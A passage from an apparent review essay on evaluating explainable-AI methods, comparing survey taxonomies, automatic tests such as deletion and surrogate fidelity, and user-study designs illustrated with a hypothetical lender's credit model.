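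- Presentation: compactness, composition and confidence
- User: context, coherence (agreement with what people already believe) and controllability

Dembinsky and colleagues classify tests of explanations instead of the methods that produce them, and include only tests that run without human participants. They found 362 publications that proposed such tests or variants of them, and merged more than 400 tests into 41 groups. Their framework, VXAI, sorts the tests by the quality tested (such as brevity or faithfulness), the type of explanation, and "contextuality", or how far the test interferes with the model or the data. DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, the project's website, lists five levels of contextuality. The lowest covers tests that use only the explanation and the input, and the highest covers tests that need specially built data or models.

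Three other reviews cover experiments on people. Rong and colleagues sorted their 97 papers by what the researchers measured (trust, understanding, usability, or the joint performance of person and AI), by type of explanation and by type of model. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers with 77 user studies. They sorted the 30 measured qualities they found into three groups: 11 concern the explanation itself, 17 the experience of working with the AI, and 2 the results of that work. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 user studies and codes the properties of the explanations, the users and the systems. It includes medical images and excludes simulated AI, while Kim and colleagues did the opposite.

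The table shows how four of the reviews treat scope and user testing.

| Review | What it covers | Local and global explanations | Tested on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers with a new explanation method | 64% explain single predictions, 30% inspect the model as a whole | 22% |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | 362 publications with a new test | Not coded | Outside the review |
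| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers with user studies | Among feature-based explanations, 33 papers local and 5 global (3 of them both) | All |
| Kim and colleagues | 73 papers with user studies | 51 local, 7 global, 15 both | All |

Only the 22% figure measures how often researchers test explanations on people, because the reviews in the last two rows excluded papers without user studies. It represents about 69 of the 312 papers, and about 16 of those 69 (23%) tested explanations on experts in the relevant field. Another 33% of the 312 papers offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. The share with user studies stayed at roughly 20% over the years up to 2020, when the data end.

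User studies often test people who would not use the system. In 33 of Kim and colleagues' 77 studies, the participants were lay people of this kind. Those 33 studies averaged 165 participants, compared with 24 in the 26 studies with expert users.

The shortage of studies on global explanations limits what a reviewer can conclude about scope. Dividing Kim and colleagues' seven global-only papers among three types of participant would leave about two or three in each group. The 15 papers that include both global and local explanations are more useful if they compare the two in the same experiment.

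Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately left scope out of VXAI. They argue that most tests work for both local and global explanations, since a researcher can average the scores for single predictions over a whole dataset. That is a fair reason to omit it from a classification of tests, but without scope, nobody can use VXAI to find out whether global explanations have been tested less than local ones.

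### One word, different categories

Reviews sometimes use the same word for different things. Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" for the share of cases in which an explanation and the model give the same output. They count it as a measure of completeness and warn that it doesn't show correctness. DFKI defines fidelity as reflecting the model's true reasoning, and includes both correctness and completeness in it. If a surrogate model agrees with the original 95% of the time, that is therefore evidence of completeness under Nauta and colleagues' scheme, but evidence of faithful reasoning under DFKI's.

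The schemes also differ on consistency. Nauta and colleagues include a test requiring that two models with identical outputs receive identical explanations. DFKI requires only that the same model and input always produce the same explanation, since different models may reach the same output in different ways. The first requirement makes sense for an applicant who wants to know what to change, because the same change would work with either model. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature would want the two explanations to differ if only one of the models used it.

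Even counting counterfactual explanations is difficult, because researchers classify them differently. Rong and colleagues give them their own category, and VXAI groups them with other examples. Nauta and colleagues have no category for them, because they sort explanations by form and a counterfactual can take several forms.

Coding the results can introduce errors too. Rong and colleagues cite Radensky and colleagues' experiments as evidence that local and global explanations work better together than alone, but that advantage was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

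Rong and colleagues also present two compatible results as a disagreement about whether white-box models are easier to understand. In the experiment by Andrew Bell's group, "white-box" described the model, while in the one by Cheng and colleagues it described the display.

Their tally of results also fails to separate harmful effects from effects too small to detect. About half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with a meaningless one, found that explanations increased trust. The results tables list all the others under "non-positive / mixed", so a study of 30 people that found no effect counts as much as a study of 1,000 that found harm.

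### Which measure suits which explanation

The type of explanation determines which tests make sense.

Deletion tests suit feature attributions because each feature's weight implies how much the prediction should change without that feature. Researchers usually remove the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and check whether the model's output falls faster than when they are removed in random order. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that proposed some version of this test.

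Deletion can produce inputs unlike anything the model learned from, such as a photograph with black squares. Some researchers retrain the model on the altered data to avoid this. But Nauta and colleagues point out that these researchers are then no longer testing the explanation against the original model.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't rank features, so it can't be tested by deleting them in order. It should be valid, meaning that the change produces the other prediction, and the distance, or size of the change, should be small. Both measures are needed. For example, cutting the refused applicant's debt to 1.5 is a smaller change than cutting it to 1, but it leaves the score at 1.5 and the loan refused.

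Some researchers also require the new case to resemble real ones, which can penalize good advice. For example, if nobody in the lender's records owed less than 2, a debt of 1 would look unrealistic, even though it would get the loan approved.

A surrogate makes predictions, so a researcher can measure its fidelity, which is how often those predictions match the original model's. Even a fidelity of 100% doesn't show that the two models have the same reasons for their predictions, as with the rule that ignored debt but would have reproduced all the lender's past decisions.

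Researchers can test whether an explanation method describes a model's reasoning by applying it to a model they already understand. The lender could run LIME on its own formula and compare its weights with the correct ones. Researchers can also create artificial data in which only one feature, such as the colour of a flower, separates the classes. This works only if the model has learned to use that feature, so they should first check that its predictions are almost perfect.

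A simpler check is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. If it changes, it passes the check, but this is only weak evidence that the explanation is right, because a wrong explanation can change too.

Comparing an explanation with what people consider the right reason is a different test. Suppose a model tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow is correct, but it will score badly against people's outlines of the animals. Nauta and colleagues therefore count agreement with human labels as coherence. VXAI puts human labels and artificial data in one group, which it links to both plausibility and fidelity. This group is the largest of the 41, with 119 publications. Dembinsky and colleagues warn, however, that human labels tend to measure plausibility.

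Claims that people understand a model or rely on it sensibly need to be tested with user tasks, because no automatic score can show either. To test understanding, researchers usually ask people to predict the model's output for new cases. The choice of task matters here too. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment in which asking people to change an input until the prediction changed revealed differences that the usual task had missed.

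For reliance, researchers have to count correct and incorrect advice separately. Suppose two loan officers each see 100 predictions, of which 75 are right.

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 75 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 80% |
| Second officer | 60 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 80% |

The second officer accepts four times as many wrong predictions, but a study that reported only agreement would not show this difference. Some studies in Kim and colleagues' review measure trust by agreement and others by a rating, and the review counts both as "trust in the AI system". Trust is the most commonly measured quality in their sample, appearing in 46 of the 77 studies, while 20 measured task performance. Kim and colleagues note that "trust" was one of their search terms, which inflates the count for trust.

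Natural-language explanations have the fewest automatic tests of their own. Dembinsky and colleagues count 41 groups of tests, of which 25 apply to feature attributions but only two have been used on natural-language explanations. They think another 15 could be adapted, but nobody has yet shown that these would work.

### Why there is no overall ranking

Suppose the lender wants to know whether a surrogate with a fidelity of 80% is better than a counterfactual explanation with a distance of €1,000. The two scores can't be compared directly because they have different units, and fidelity should be high while distance should be low.

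The lender could convert the distance to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − distance / maximum distance

But it has to choose the maximum, and that choice can change which of the same two explanations scores higher. The counterfactual scores 0.9, above the surrogate's 0.8, if the maximum is the largest debt in its records, 10, but only 0.5 if the maximum is the applicant's own debt, 2.

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine scores, including comparison with a random explanation and weighted averages. Dembinsky and colleagues find that researchers haven't agreed on any of them, and few tests have a threshold for a good score. They recommend comparing each explanation with a simple or random baseline on the same measure. This comparison shows whether the surrogate is better than a guess and whether the counterfactual is closer than an arbitrary approved applicant, but not which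 of the two to use.

Some explanations also have an advantage because they are built to do well on the measure used to evaluate them. Programs that search for counterfactuals often minimize distance, so a short distance mostly confirms that the search worked. A surrogate fitted to match the model's outputs has the same advantage on fidelity.

To compare the two explanations, the lender could show each one to a different group of applicants and count how many in each group work out the right amount of debt to pay off. The result would rank the explanations for that task only. The counterfactual would probably rank higher, but the surrogate might do better if the applicants had to predict decisions about other people.

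### When five things change at once

Comparisons between studies are harder still. The following two studies are invented.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Local | Global |
| Structure | Feature weights | Rules |
| Data | Photographs | Credit records |
| Users | Developers | Lay people |
| Task | Find the model's errors | Predict the model's decisions |
| Gain in accuracy from the explanation | 12 points | 2 points |

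It is tempting to conclude that local explanations work better than global ones. But five dimensions changed, and the two studies provide only one difference:

10 = scope + structure + data + users + task

Each word stands for the number of points added by changing from B to A on that dimension. Scope might account for all 10 points, or the developers' experience might add 15 and the local scope subtract 5, in which case global explanations would be better. More studies of the same two kinds would make the 10-point estimate more precise but would not show how much each dimension contributes.

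To isolate scope, a researcher has to keep the other four fixed. With the lender's model, the credit data, lay participants and rules as the only structure, the researcher could randomly assign people to three groups:

- No explanation.
- A local rule for someone who earns 3: "At your income, we approve you if you owe at most 1."
- The global rules: "Below an income of 4, we approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 2. From 4 upwards, we approve anyone whose income exceeds a fifth of their debt by at least 2."

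All participants would then predict the same 20 decisions, ten about applicants who earn 3 and ten about applicants who earn more. The first group of participants, which sees no explanation, is necessary because, as Rong and colleagues point out, a comparison of explanations alone always has a winner, even if none of them helps.

The study also needs both kinds of question, because people with the local rule could do well on the first ten and have to guess on the others. A study with only the first ten might find no difference, and one with only the last ten would favour the global rules. The global version is also longer, so any difference could come from the extra reading. The researcher could add a neutral sentence to the local rule to make the lengths equal.

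This experiment would show the effect of scope for rules, but the effect might differ for weights. A second experiment could vary both dimensions by using four groups. Suppose the groups predicted the following shares of decisions correctly (the figures are also invented).

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70% | 60% |
| Rules | 62% | 72% |

Accuracy averages 66% for both local and global explanations, so a reviewer who coded only scope would report that scope makes no difference. Yet scope changes accuracy by 10 points in each row.

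Testing every combination of the five dimensions, with two options each, would take 32 groups. At 50 people per group, this would require 1,600 participants, more than the largest study Kim and colleagues reviewed, which had 1,343. Researchers who want only the average effect of each dimension need fewer participants. The best evidence will probably come from experiments that vary one or two dimensions and describe the others in enough detail for someone to repeat the work with a different model or group of users.

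### Objections to the categories

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers that contain or discuss such classifications. He argues that researchers build them in incompatible ways and often present overlapping categories as if they were separate. He found four approaches, and LIME fits differently into each:

- By how the method works, LIME belongs with methods that make small changes to the input.
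- By its result, LIME could count as a surrogate model or as feature importance.
- By concept, it is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local.
- Mixed schemes combine these approaches, so LIME could belong under simplification, feature relevance or local explanation.

A review's conclusion can depend on whether it classifies LIME as a feature attribution or a surrogate. Suppose four studies of other feature attributions and two studies of LIME found a benefit, while four studies of other surrogates found none. A reviewer who counts LIME as an attribution will report a benefit in all six attribution studies and none of the four surrogate studies. A reviewer who counts it as a surrogate will report a benefit in all four attribution studies and two of the six surrogate studies, and would conclude that surrogates sometimes work.

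Speith does not think one approach should replace the others. He argues that someone who develops methods needs to know how they work, while someone choosing a method for an application needs to know what it produces. He proposes three remedies: a new taxonomy that includes the existing ones, a database of methods, and a decision tree that helps people choose.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel, 2023) merges the categories from more than 50 surveys into a single taxonomy that covers the problem to be explained, the method that explains it and the measures for evaluating it. A merged taxonomy helps readers translate between papers that use different terms, but it makes results harder to compare because each added dimension splits the same studies into smaller groups.

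A database that allows several labels per method lets readers filter by the dimensions they care about. Nauta and colleagues offer something similar, a website where people can filter the 312 papers in their review by type of data, explanation and task. A reader could find LIME-like methods there under two labels, but would need to avoid counting the same paper twice.

Kacper Sokol and Julia Vogt raise a different objection in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024). An explanation system consists of the program that calculates the explanation, the chart or text that the user sees, and the way the system communicates with the user. They argue that researchers should evaluate these parts separately, mainly with algorithmic tests for the calculation and user studies for the presentation.

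Suppose the lender shows applicants a bar chart with a LIME weight of −0.80 for debt, instead of the correct −1, and many pay off the wrong amount. The chart may be confusing as well as wrong, and a study of the whole system can't separate the two effects. Presentation can matter a great deal, as it did when Silva and colleagues presented percentages in a table or in a sentence. If a reviewer records the result under "feature attribution", it counts against the whole category.

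The whole still needs testing after the parts have been tested, because people can misread even a correct explanation, as Xuan and colleagues found. It makes sense to check the numbers first, since a user study of a wrong explanation mostly measures how convincing it is.

Studies in the same cell can also differ in important ways. Kim and colleagues imagine two studies that add the same kind of SHAP explanation to similar models, but only one finds that the explanation increases trust. Nobody could say why, because the studies would probably have measured trust differently. Of the 73 papers in their review, only 19 used a questionnaire or scale that at least one other paper also used. Four used the same scale for satisfaction with explanations, but none reported using it in its original form. Two increased the number of answer options from three to five and dropped a question, one used seven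 options and five of the nine questions, and one did not say which version it used.

Kim and colleagues want researchers to agree on definitions and standard questionnaires, so that any remaining differences reflect the users or their work. An earlier interview study by Kim and another group of colleagues gives an example of such a difference. At financial companies, staff who approved credit and staff who looked for fraud both received a score and a list of the features that had contributed most to it. The list seemed to suit the credit staff, who check one factor after another. The fraud staff said it was not enough, because they had to combine the factors into a plausible story of how someone had committed the fraud. Most reviewers would put both groups in the same cell, because both were non-technical finance experts who received local feature weights.
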